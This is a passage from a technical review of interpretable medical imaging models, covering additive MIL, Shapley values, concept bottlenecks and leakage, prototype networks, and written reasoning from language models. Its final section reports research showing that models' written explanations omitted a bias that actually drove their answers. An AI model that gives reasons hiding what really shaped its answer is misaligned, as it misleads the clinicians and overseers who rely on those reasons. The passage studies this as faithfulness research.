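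The classifier of the three-patch slide doubles its input, so the patch scores are the earlier contributions of 2.7 for A, −1.8 for B and 0 for C. The logit is 0.9 whether the doubling comes before or after the addition. The order matters when the classifier is non-linear. An example in the section on attention used −2 + 5 × max(0, z − 1) and two tumour patches, each with a weighted feature of 0.9. Adding first gives z = 1.8 and a logit of 2. If the classifier handles each patch separately, neither patch exceeds the threshold of 1, and the logit is −2 (counting the constant once). Moving the classifier before the addition therefore produces a different model, which developers have to train again. That model could still learn to require both patches, for instance with a score of 4 for each and a constant of −6.

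Javed and colleagues used the scores for each diagnosis to trace errors. Their model misclassified a papillary kidney tumour as the chromophobe type. The heatmaps showed that it had correctly identified the papillary regions but had classified a piece of adrenal gland, which is rare on such slides, as chromophobe tumour. In lymph nodes, several false positives came from germinal centres, which are normal clusters of immune cells. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that PathAI, where Javed and colleagues worked, uses additive heatmaps in a product that scores breast cancer slides for HER2, a protein that guides treatment.

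Two details of the experiments weaken the link between the heatmap and the diagnosis. To draw the heatmaps, Javed and colleagues passed each score through a sigmoid, which turns 2.7, −1.8 and 0 into 0.94, 0.14 and 0.5. The displayed values no longer add up to the logit, and very large scores become indistinguishable from large ones. The model also processed patches in groups of 48 to 1,600, and a majority vote among the groups decided the slide's diagnosis. The patch scores therefore add up exactly to the logit of their group, but not to the result for the whole slide.

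### Are the contributions Shapley values?

Javed and colleagues state a theorem that a patch's contribution in Additive MIL is proportional to its Shapley value, and they conclude that the model assigns credit optimally without any approximation. The theorem is easy to verify for a plain sum. Each patch adds the same amount regardless of the order in which patches are added, so its Shapley value, which is the average over all orders, is that amount.

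In Additive MIL, however, the amount can change. The score of patch k contains its attention weight a_k, which the softmax computes from all the patches on the slide. The contributions match the Shapley values if the weights keep their full-slide values when patches are missing. They generally don't match if someone deletes tissue and reruns the model, because the remaining weights then rescale to sum to 1. The three-patch slide shows the difference:

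| Patch removed | Logit predicted by subtracting its contribution | Logit when the model is rerun |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.8 | −3.27 |
| B | 2.7 | 4.91 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 |

Removing B would raise the logit by 4.0, although a pathologist might expect a rise of 1.8 from B's contribution of −1.8. The Shapley values calculated earlier from reruns on every selection of patches were 5.04 for A, −4.05 for B and −0.09 for C. They aren't proportional to the contributions, since the ratio of Shapley value to contribution is 1.9 for A and 2.25 for B, and C's contribution is 0.

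The gap comes from interactions between patches. Bordt and von Luxburg, in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, connect the two approaches through a family of explanations that can include terms for groups of inputs as well as for single ones. A complete breakdown of this kind for the three-patch slide is:

| Patches | Term |
|---|---|
| A alone | 6 |
| B alone | −4 |
| C alone | 0 |
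| A and B together | −1 |
| A and C together | −1.09 |
| B and C together | 0.73 |
| All three together | 0.26 |

The terms add up to 0.9. Shapley values divide each joint term equally among its patches, so A receives 6 − 1/2 − 1.09/2 + 0.26/3 = 5.04. The joint terms exist only because the patches compete for attention weight. The additive heatmap cannot show them separately, although its three numbers also add up to 0.9.

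The theorem therefore depends on what it means for a patch to be absent, which Shapley-based methods define differently. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) lists methods that retrain the model without the input and others that replace the input with values drawn in various ways. Holding the attention weights fixed is a legitimate way to divide up a logit that the model has already computed, but a poor guide to what would happen if the tissue were not there. Researchers can estimate Shapley values for an attention model separately, as *Shapley Values-enabled Progressive Pseudo Bag Augmentation for Whole-Slide Image Classification* (2023) does, using attention to speed up the calculation.

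### An X-ray as 64 separate votes

The problem of shifting weights disappears if the model has no attention. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, designed a chest X-ray model with a fixed average:

1. The software cuts an image of 512 × 512 pixels into 64 squares of 64 × 64 pixels.
2. One network processes each square separately and gives it a logit for each of 14 labels, such as pneumothorax or an enlarged heart.
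3. The model averages the 64 logits for each label and converts the average into a probability.

No information passes between squares before the average. Changing one square changes only that square's logit, and the average changes by exactly 1/64 as much as that logit. Training needs only labels for whole images.

The model averages logits rather than probabilities so that high logits in a few squares can outweigh low ones in the rest. Suppose a small pneumothorax is visible in two of the 64 squares and the other 62 each have a logit of −1. The average is positive if the two squares each have logits above 31. If the model converted logits to probabilities before averaging, those two squares could add at most 2/64, or about 0.03, to the average.

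A map of 64 squares looks coarse, so Wienholt and colleagues also shift the image by a few pixels, rerun the model and average the resulting maps. Shifts of 16 pixels require 16 runs, and shifts of one pixel require 4,096. The diagnosis comes from only one grid, so the averaged map includes scores that did not contribute to the diagnosis.

In another version, they multiply the squares' logits by the predicted probability of the finding. For enlarged hearts, the same model's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline in 46.4% of cases with this version and in 26.9% with the raw logits. On a single grid, the multiplication can't move the brightest point, because every square is multiplied by the same number. The results probably differ because each shifted copy has its own probability, so the copies count unequally in the smoothed map.

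The map can expose local shortcuts. In one image that the model wrongly labelled as showing a pneumothorax, the highlighted squares followed the chest tube. The post hoc methods that Wienholt and colleagues applied to a standard network also highlighted the tube, but less clearly. But a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one manufacturer's scanners, shifts all 64 squares together and leaves the map nearly uniform.

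### BagNets, SoftCAM and B-cos networks

Convolutional networks can also produce additive maps without cutting up the image first. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge designed BagNets, networks in which each feature depends on a small window, for example 33 × 33 pixels. The network scores every window and averages the scores. Small windows suit diabetic eye disease, whose early signs are tiny. Donteu and colleagues (2023) trained a BagNet on retinal photographs with a penalty that pushes most window scores towards zero, so that only a few regions stand out.

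Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, modifies standard networks instead. An ordinary network averages its features over the image before classifying them. SoftCAM applies the classifier to every cell of the last feature grid, which gives one map of scores per diagnosis, and then averages each map:

probabilities = softmax(average over cells of classifier(features of the cell))

SoftCAM makes the same switch as Additive MIL, and in both cases it has no effect if the classifier is linear. ResNet-50, one of the two networks in the study, has a single linear layer after the average. With the same weights, the original network and its SoftCAM version therefore give identical diagnoses, and the new maps are the class activation maps that could already be computed from the original. Berens nevertheless describes the original as a black box and the modified network as self-explaining. The other network,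 VGG-16, has several layers after the features, so the switch changes the model.

SoftCAM can also train the maps directly with optional penalties on the cell scores. One penalizes their absolute size and pushes weak scores to zero, while another discourages large scores and produces smoother maps. With the first penalty, ResNet-50 classified retinal photographs about as accurately as before, but the average share of cells with positive scores in diseased eyes rose from 27% to 55%. Both versions have exact maps, so the change reflects a difference between the two trained networks, not an error in either map. Accuracy alone gives a developer no particular reason to prefer one map over the other.

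SoftCAM's maps can mislead in two other ways. First, the softmax depends only on the differences between the scores for the possible diagnoses, so a region that scores 3 for both "diseased" and "healthy" looks important on the disease map but has no effect on the result. Second, each cell of a ResNet-50 grid can draw on an area several hundred pixels wide, so although the scores add up exactly, a cell's score may partly reflect a lesion elsewhere.

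B-cos networks break the logit down to individual pixels. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the usual weighted sum wᵀx with

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × wᵀx

where w has length 1 and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input matches the pattern of the weights. A larger B suppresses poor matches more strongly. For any one image, the whole network then reduces to a weighted sum of the pixel values, apart from a fixed constant.

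These pixel weights depend on the entire image. For example, suppose a unit with B = 2 and weights of 0.6 and 0.8 receives inputs of 5 and 0. The weighted sum is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8, all of it from the first input. If the second input rises to 5, the cosine rises to 0.99 and the output to 6.93. The first input now contributes 2.97 instead of 1.8, although its value hasn't changed.

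B-cos networks also avoid a problem that integrated gradients has with black pixels. They receive each pixel's brightness together with one minus that brightness, so a black pixel can contribute to the score. This matters for pneumothorax, where the air appears dark on an X-ray. Kleinmann and colleagues (2025) found that standard B-cos networks produced severe visual artefacts in explanations of chest X-rays, and reduced these artefacts by changing how the network shrinks its feature grids.

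All these models have exact sums, but they differ in whether a region's score depends on that region alone:

| Model | Parts that add up to the logit | Can a change elsewhere alter a part's score? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive MIL | Slide patches | Yes, through the attention weights |
| MedicalPatchNet | Separate squares | No |
| BagNet | Small overlapping windows | Only if it falls inside the window |
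| SoftCAM with ResNet-50 | Cells of the last feature grid | Yes, because each cell draws on a wide area |
| B-cos network | Pixels | Yes, because the pixel weights depend on the whole image |

### Findings that exist only in combination

A model that scores each region separately can't recognise a finding that depends on how distant regions relate. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, which often involves both an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs. MedicalPatchNet can add up the evidence for each sign, but it can't treat the combination as further evidence. It did clearly worse than the standard network only on pneumonia, and larger squares helped.

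*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection to Additive MIL, arguing that additive models may perform poorly on some tasks because they limit interactions between patches. For example, a single patch may not be enough to distinguish a benign adenoma with highly abnormal cells from a cancer, because the two can look alike at that scale. A gene mutation may alter the tumour, its surroundings and the healthy tissue, and a model may need all three to detect it.

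They tested this on sets of handwritten digits. In one task, a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. No sum of fixed scores can reproduce this rule. The sets {0, 1} and {2, 3} are positive, while {0, 2} and {1, 3} are negative. The two positive sets contain the same four digits as the two negative ones, so their combined scores are equal, and the positive sets can't both score above a threshold while the negative sets both score below it. Additive MIL can partly avoid this limit because its attention weights change with the other digits in the set.

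The other tasks were to tell whether a set contained an 8, a 9, both or neither, and whether it contained more different digits from {4, 6, 8} than from {5, 7, 9}. The table gives the AUC of the predictions and a score for how well each explanation separated supporting from opposing digits, where 1 is perfect. The attention model's explanations come from a version of relevance propagation that Hense and colleagues developed, and Additive MIL's are its own patch scores.

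| Task | AUC, attention model | AUC, Additive MIL | Explanation score, attention model | Explanation score, Additive MIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, both or neither | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| More digits of one group | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Consecutive digits | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The lower explanation scores don't show that the additive maps were unfaithful. The test compared the maps with the rule that defined the task, and a faithful map of a model that has learned the rule badly will differ from that rule. Hense and colleagues call the additive explanations "faithful by design", which is one reason they left Additive MIL out of their tests on real slides. That description overstates how faithful the explanations would be in those tests, which deleted patches and reran the model. The three-patch slide shows that additive contributions can predict the effect of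 a deletion badly.

The alternative from Hense and colleagues also holds the attention weights constant. On the three-patch slide it would give 2.7, −1.8 and 0, the same as Additive MIL. Its advantage is that developers can keep a non-linear classifier or a transformer, but it doesn't account for how the weights rescale when tissue is missing.

Javed and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the additive constraint makes a model less expressive, but said they had found no practical example of this. Their additive models predicted about as well as the originals on breast cancer metastases and on subtypes of lung and kidney cancer. Hense and colleagues regard metastasis detection and lung subtyping as easy tasks, so these results are little guide to how well additive models predict mutations.

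An additive model can learn combinations of patches if it shares information between them before scoring each one. The scores still add up to the logit, but a patch's score may then contain information from anywhere on the slide, so the heatmap no longer reliably shows where the evidence was. Javed and colleagues also built an additive version of TransMIL, a transformer for slides that shares information in this way. Hense and colleagues did not include that version in their digit tests.

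### A location without a reason

Even when the scores are strictly local, an opaque network computes each one. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that MedicalPatchNet's maps show where the evidence for a finding lies, but not what the network recognised there. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Additive MIL, describing its heatmaps as of limited use to the people who interpret them.

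In the pneumonia model, by contrast, each term had a name, so a doctor could recognise the asthma effect and question it. *SI-MIL* (2023) uses named terms for tissue slides. It trains a linear model alongside a conventional MIL network, using measurements of cell nuclei that pathologists can understand. A separate program has to find and classify the nuclei first. If it misclassifies a cell, the linear model adds up the wrong measurements, and they appear in the explanation under the wrong names.

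## Diagnosing through named findings or typical examples

Like the pneumonia model, a concept bottleneck bases its output on terms that a doctor can recognise. It first predicts clinical findings, such as a bone spur, from the image, then derives the diagnosis from those findings alone. Prototype networks instead compare parts of the image with stored examples that a doctor can look at.

### From image to findings to diagnosis

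Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this design to grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays. Similar models had existed since at least 2009, but ordinary deep networks had overtaken them in accuracy. The newer version has two parts. A network g turns the image x into one number per finding, and a smaller network f computes the diagnosis from those numbers. Each training image needs a recorded diagnosis y and a recorded value c_j for every finding j. The loss function is

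L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

L_Y penalises a wrong diagnosis, L_C penalises a wrong finding, and λ sets how much the findings count. With λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the recorded findings, and f learns to derive the diagnosis from the recorded findings. The two parts work together only after training.
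- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the findings that g predicts, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising L, so g can adjust its findings in whatever way helps the diagnosis.

The knee dataset had 36,369 data points, each labelled with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so the task suits a bottleneck unusually well. The three versions of the bottleneck model had root mean square errors of 0.42 to 0.44 grades, about the same as a network without a bottleneck.

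Koh and colleagues also tried a post hoc alternative, in which they trained an ordinary network and then fitted linear formulas to predict the findings from its features. These formulas had an average error of 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate formula would show only that the features contain information about bone spurs, not that the network's grade depends on it.

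### Correcting a finding

A clinician who disagrees with a finding can change its score and let f recompute the diagnosis. In an invented example, the logit for severe arthritis is −3 + 2 × narrowing + 2.5 × bone spur, where each finding has a score from 0 to 1. If the network scores narrowing at 0.8 and the bone spur at 0.9, the logit is 0.85 and the probability is 0.70. A radiologist who recognises the supposed spur as an image artefact sets its score to 0, which lowers the logit to −1.4 and the probability to 0.20. Correcting a finding named by a side branch wouldn't change the diagnosis, because the diagnosis isn't computed from that branch's output.

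Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted findings with the recorded ones. Replacing two of the ten lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. They did not have radiologists work with the model, and they assumed that every correction was right. When all ten findings were replaced, the independently trained model did best, since its f had been trained on recorded findings.

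Most of the original error came from reading the X-ray rather than combining the findings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of only 0.16 when f was given all ten recorded findings. Correcting a finding shows only how the model responds. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Changing the swelling score could improve the predicted grade, although reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

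In *CoPA*, Dong, Lin and Yang (2025) used corrections to test faithfulness in a model for skin lesions. The model predicts the seven findings of a dermatology checklist, such as whether the pigment network is typical or atypical. For each finding, it compares image features from every layer of the network with text descriptions of the possible values, and turns the similarities into confidences. It then blends the descriptions by confidence and uses a weighted sum of the blends to classify the lesion as melanoma or a harmless mole.

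The researchers corrected one or two wrong findings per image, or falsified one or two correct ones:

| Change to the findings | Accuracy | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | – |
| One corrected | 86.5% | +0.5 |
| Two corrected | 87.1% | +1.1 |
| One falsified | 83.6% | −2.4 |
| Two falsified | 82.8% | −3.2 |

All four changes go in the expected direction, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on its findings. But the effects are small, amounting to between one and four of the roughly 124 test images (averaged over three runs). CoPA gets 77% of findings right, which leaves an average of 1.6 wrong findings per image. Correcting up to two findings per image should therefore fix most of these errors, yet nearly 13% of the diagnoses remained wrong. The seven findings may not be enough to determine the diagnosis, or the classifier may combine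 them badly. The falsification results are also hard to interpret, because a model that relied entirely on its findings could still have reached the right diagnosis from the five or six unchanged ones.

### Leakage: what a graded score can hide

Findings in a bottleneck are usually graded scores, and a score of 0.93 can carry more information than "present". Leakage occurs when the classifier uses that extra information. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A network could score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and do the opposite for dogs. The classifier could then use the scores to tell the animals apart, even though the findings themselves don't distinguish them.

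In an invented medical version, every lesion in a dataset has both an irregular pigment network and irregular dots, so the true findings say nothing about the diagnosis. The classifier computes the logit as 100 × (network − dots):

| Lesion | Network score | Dots score | Logit | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Harmless mole | 0.90 | 0.95 | −5 | 0.01 |
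| Either one, after a doctor confirms both findings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

All the findings are correct, but the stated reasons are the same for both lesions, so they can't explain why the diagnoses differ. When a doctor confirms the findings by setting them to 1, the hidden signal disappears and the model's diagnosis is no better than a guess.

Joint training favors this code. If both parts of the loss use the usual logarithmic penalty, scoring a finding 0.90 instead of 0.95 raises the loss by about 0.05, while being able to diagnose the lesion instead of guessing lowers it by almost 0.69. A larger λ increases the penalty for using the code, but the network can still use it with scores of 0.951 and 0.949 and a classifier that multiplies the difference by 2,500.

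A missing finding is a common cause of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using findings such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the findings. If the network detects signs of spread in the tissue, training can encode that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the hidden signal about spread.

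The original knee experiment shows how strong leakage can be. Margeloiu and colleagues retrained the knee models with only one finding at a time, using the same λ as Koh and colleagues:

| How the grade was predicted | Error with one finding (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
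| From the recorded findings themselves | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single predicted finding gave a much more accurate grade than the true value of that finding could, so its score must have carried other information about the grade. This kind of leakage helps a model with only one finding more than a model with ten, and with all ten findings joint training had no advantage over sequential training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the full knee model leaked.

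Leakage can also be part of the design. Concept embedding models represent each finding with a list of numbers instead of one score, which leaves room for other information. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a model classified birds about equally well after developers removed up to 90% of the named findings.

A bottleneck also doesn't explain how the model gets from the image to each finding. Margeloiu and colleagues applied integrated gradients and other post hoc methods to models trained on bird images and found that the saliency map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even with independent training. The researchers acknowledge that the maps may be partly at fault, but a model can still name a finding correctly by using a shortcut.

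### Tests for leakage

Accurate findings don't rule out leakage, as the two lesions show. One test for leakage is to give the model findings that are useless by design. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) did this with artificial data and found that a model with graded scores still classified the cases accurately. When the scores were rounded to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should.

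Another test is to replace the predicted findings with the true ones. If the diagnosis gets worse, the classifier was probably relying on something else in the scores. This happened in the knee experiment when Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can respond well to such corrections and still leak.

They propose measuring the leaked information directly. For finding i, their score is

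CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ_i is the predicted finding, c_i the true one, I the mutual information and H(y) the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. In the lesion example, the true findings reveal nothing about the diagnosis and each predicted score reveals it completely, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much the predicted findings reveal about one another beyond what the true ones do.

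Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost through corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest value came from the only medical dataset, HAM10K, in which models classify skin lesions as benign or malignant from 18 findings. The estimates also depend on technical choices. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar measure was more stable with some classifiers than with others.

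A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. The ECBM scored near zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its findings. Developers therefore need to check that a model bases its diagnosis on the findings before they interpret the score.

### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

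The simplest remedy is to train the two parts independently and round each finding to 0 or 1 before it reaches the classifier. Both invented lesions then become "present, present", and the model can no longer distinguish them. Parisini and colleagues regard such models as free of leakage by construction. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the findings take. For example, a jointly trained network could still report a false finding as a code, even with rounding.

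Rounding lowers accuracy when the list of findings is incomplete. On HAM10K, a classifier that received the true findings was right 99.9% of the time with the full list and 84.0% after the researchers removed a significant fraction of it. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend checking how well the recorded findings predict the diagnosis before building a bottleneck. They found that raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and that very high values can make training fail. A linear final step, which developers often choose because it is easy to read, increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the true relationship was not linear. In those cases, the network shifted some of the complexity into the findings.

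Havasi and colleagues keep the findings binary and add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts for whatever the list lacks. They also estimate how complete the list is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is 1 if the findings contain everything the image reveals about the diagnosis, and 0 if they contain nothing useful. A user can switch off the side channel when every reason for a diagnosis must be a named finding. The other change is to have the model predict the findings one at a time, using the earlier ones to predict each new one, so that it can learn when two findings never occur together.

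*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Lists of findings are nearly always incomplete, and few people will accept a much less accurate model for the sake of a complete explanation. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information covers what the list lacks and stays separate from the part of the score that a user corrects. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong predictions made after every finding is replaced with its true value.

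One test of the idea used a bird model with 22 named findings and 500 unnamed features. The model identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a leak-free bottleneck model, and corrections still improved its accuracy. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the leak-free model's five largest, about the same overlap as between two leak-free models (4.5). Without the added penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

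These results show that corrections can be useful despite leakage. The explanation is still incomplete, because the gain of 26 percentage points came from information outside the named findings. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but points out that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of findings can't fully explain the correct diagnosis either. However, the leak-free model's list does account for the model's own output, even when that output is wrong, while a doctor using the leaky model can't tell from the list which diagnoses depended on something unnamed.

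### Prototypes: this looks like that

Some findings are easier to show than to name. Early prototype networks compared whole images with stored examples, which, as Ullah, Zia and colleagues (2024), in *An inherently interpretable deep learning model for local explanations using visual concepts*, note, often looked unrealistic. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares parts of images instead. Its convolutional layers produce a grid of features, and each prototype is a list of features of the same length as one cell. The similarity between the image and a prototype is

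s = max over cells of log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where d is the distance between the features of the cell and those of the prototype, and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match gives 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The logit is a weighted sum of the similarities. If a breast mass has a similarity of 2.4 to a prototype with a weight of 1.5 and 0.7 to another with a weight of −1, the logit is 2.9 and the probability of cancer 0.95.

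Training pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own class and away from those of other classes. The software then replaces every prototype with the closest matching features from a training image of the same class. It can then show that region of the training image beside the new case, and the similarity it reports is the same number used to compute the logit.

Barnett and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to mammography in a model called IAIA-BL. Its prototypes show types of mass margin, such as smooth or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards), and the model derives the risk of cancer from the margin scores. It therefore combines prototypes with a bottleneck of named findings. Mammography datasets are small and contain misleading details, so a prototype can easily end up representing healthy tissue. To prevent this, Barnett and colleagues had radiologists mark the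 relevant regions on some training images and penalised prototypes that responded to other regions.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) objected that two regions can be close in the network's features without looking alike to a person. After they altered bird photographs so slightly that the change was hard to see, a prototype of a head matched a bird's belly. Ordinary JPEG compression could also change the similarity scores. The network still used these scores in its calculation, but readers would be wrong to assume that "similar" referred to visible shape. In the same way, a network could match two mammograms because they came from the same scanner.

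Researchers have addressed this in several ways. The marked regions in IAIA-BL limit where a prototype responds, but not what it responds to there. Nauta and colleagues changed the colour, contrast, texture or shape of an image and measured how much the similarity fell, which shows what a match depends on. Their later model, PIP-Net (2023), learns to assign the same prototype to differently cropped and coloured versions of one patch. This makes the prototypes less sensitive to those changes, though not necessarily to others, such as scanner noise. The test on altered images is an after-the-fact explanation, so even a built-in comparison may need one before a doctor can interpret it.

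### Slide models without hand-labelled findings

Labelling findings in thousands of patches per slide would take pathologists far too long. Three recent slide models obtain them in other ways.

Concept MIL, the model in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, uses a vision-language model called CONCH, which learned to match pathology images with their captions. GPT-4o proposed findings, such as "enlarged nuclei", and a pathologist revised the list. The score of a finding in a patch is the similarity between CONCH's features for the patch and for the phrase. An attention network selects 20 patches, and each finding c contributes

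κ_c = w_c β_c Σ_j f_jc

to the logit, where f_jc is its score in patch j, w_c a fixed weight and β_c a weight computed for that slide.

The accuracy of the names depends on the vision-language model. CONCH gave patches of fat high scores for "fibrous tissue", so a pathologist checked five high-scoring patches for every finding, and the researchers dropped findings that didn't match their patches. The final lists also include "tumor cells" and "neoplastic cells", which come close to restating the diagnosis. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that, on ordinary photographs, labels from such models can differ considerably from expert labels and a classifier can often be right even when its findings are poor. Similarity scores can also leak information because they are graded, and nobody can calculate the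 CTL without labelled findings.

The attention network that chooses the 20 patches uses unnamed image features. When the researchers trained the findings branch alone, its AUC for breast cancer metastases was 0.688, compared with 0.916 for the full model. The gap was much smaller on prostate biopsies (0.955 against 0.977). Finding metastases therefore seems to depend heavily on guidance from the unnamed features, which the list of contributions doesn't cover. For metastases, the model's five most important findings overlapped 38% to 55% with those chosen by three pathologists, whose choices overlapped 60% to 65% with one another. This comparison only measures plausibility.

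*SI-MIL* replaces phrases with measurements of cell nuclei, such as their size, shape, texture and spacing. These measurements have fixed definitions, so training for the diagnosis can't give them hidden meanings, as it can with learned scores. Opaque networks still choose the patches and weight each measurement, and either the choice or the weights could carry information that the measurements don't. A pathologist reviewed the ten most important measurements for each of 20 breast cancer slides and judged 44.5% highly relevant, 28.3% moderately relevant and 27.2% irrelevant. This review tests plausibility, since it measures agreement with an expert, although *SI-MIL* presents it as a test of faithfulness.

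ProtoMIL needs no list in advance. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each patch's features as a combination of a few patterns chosen from a large set:

h = max(0, W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec h

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ_i |h_i|

Here x contains the 512 features that CONCH computes for a patch, h contains the strengths of 2,048 possible patterns, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The last term pushes most strengths to zero. On average, about ten patterns were active in a patch, and only 74 were ever active across 7.7 million patches. A pathologist named each pattern after looking at the ten patches that activated it most strongly. The slide's logit is a sum of contributions from the patterns, with each patch weighted by attention.

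The pathologist's review found that three of the ten patterns that contributed most to the prostate model represented blurred areas or tissue borders, a problem that a location map might have hidden. Sun and colleagues set the unwanted patterns to zero and retrained the model, and its accuracy stayed at 91.6%. They report that the patterns no longer affected the predictions, but setting them to zero guaranteed this. Other patterns could still carry traces of blur. Adding blur to sharp slides and rerunning the retrained model would show whether it still responds to blur.

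The contributions are intrinsic to the model, but the patterns are named post hoc. The model uses the strength h_i, not the name, to compute the logit, so its prediction would be the same if the pathologist had named the pattern wrongly or not at all. "Pattern 12 added 0.8 to the cancer score" describes the calculation, while "irregular glands added 0.8" also depends on an interpretation of ten patches. Those patches show only the strongest responses, and the pattern may stand for something else when it is weakly active. The pathologist judged that 75% of the patterns found in the breast cancer dataset and 86% of those in the prostate dataset had a single meaning, so some names are doubtful.

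Choosing the names before training doesn't guarantee that they fit either. In the knee models, a single named finding accounted for much of the grade. Researchers could detect the mismatch because the knee dataset has a recorded value for every finding, which they could compare with the predicted one. For ProtoMIL, a comparable check could have pathologists label patches across the full range of a pattern's strength, without knowing how strong it is in each patch, to see whether the name still fits.

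## Written reasons from language models

A concept bottleneck computes its diagnosis only from a fixed list of findings. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in prose. Its wording is unrestricted, and its diagnosis need not depend on the findings it describes. It might diagnose pneumothorax and write that a thin line marks the edge of the collapsed lung. That sentence could have influenced the diagnosis only if the model wrote it before the answer.

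### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token from the image, the question and everything it has written so far. Let x stand for the image and question, y for the answer and r for the reasons. A model that answers first follows

P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

and a model that reasons first follows

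P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

In the first formula, the reasons r are written after the answer and don't affect it, so they are post hoc. In the second, the answer depends on r, and researchers call r a chain of thought. This makes the text look like an intrinsic explanation, but the answer also depends directly on the image x, so the image can affect the diagnosis in ways the text doesn't show.

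In an invented example, a model writes that the edge of the lung is visible. Its logit for pneumothorax is −2 + 1 (for that sentence) + 3 (for a chest drain in the image) = 2, a probability of 0.88. Removing the sentence lowers the probability to 0.73, so the text does affect the prediction. Removing the drain instead lowers it to 0.27, although the text never mentions a drain.

The three questions from the opening section give these answers:

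| Explanation | Learned with the model? | Prediction passes through it? | Prediction a simple function of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons written after the answer | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning written before the answer | Yes | Partly | No |
| Findings in a concept bottleneck with a linear last step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a text faithful only if it names the factors that mattered and the conclusion depends on the steps it states. The text doesn't have to describe every internal computation. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning, 35 of them medical. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim relied on the text being a true account of the model's computation.

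### Adding a misleading hint

One way to test a model's written reasons is to add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the reasons mention it. The test comes from outside medicine. Barez and colleagues describe how Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position on new questions, but their explanations never mentioned it.

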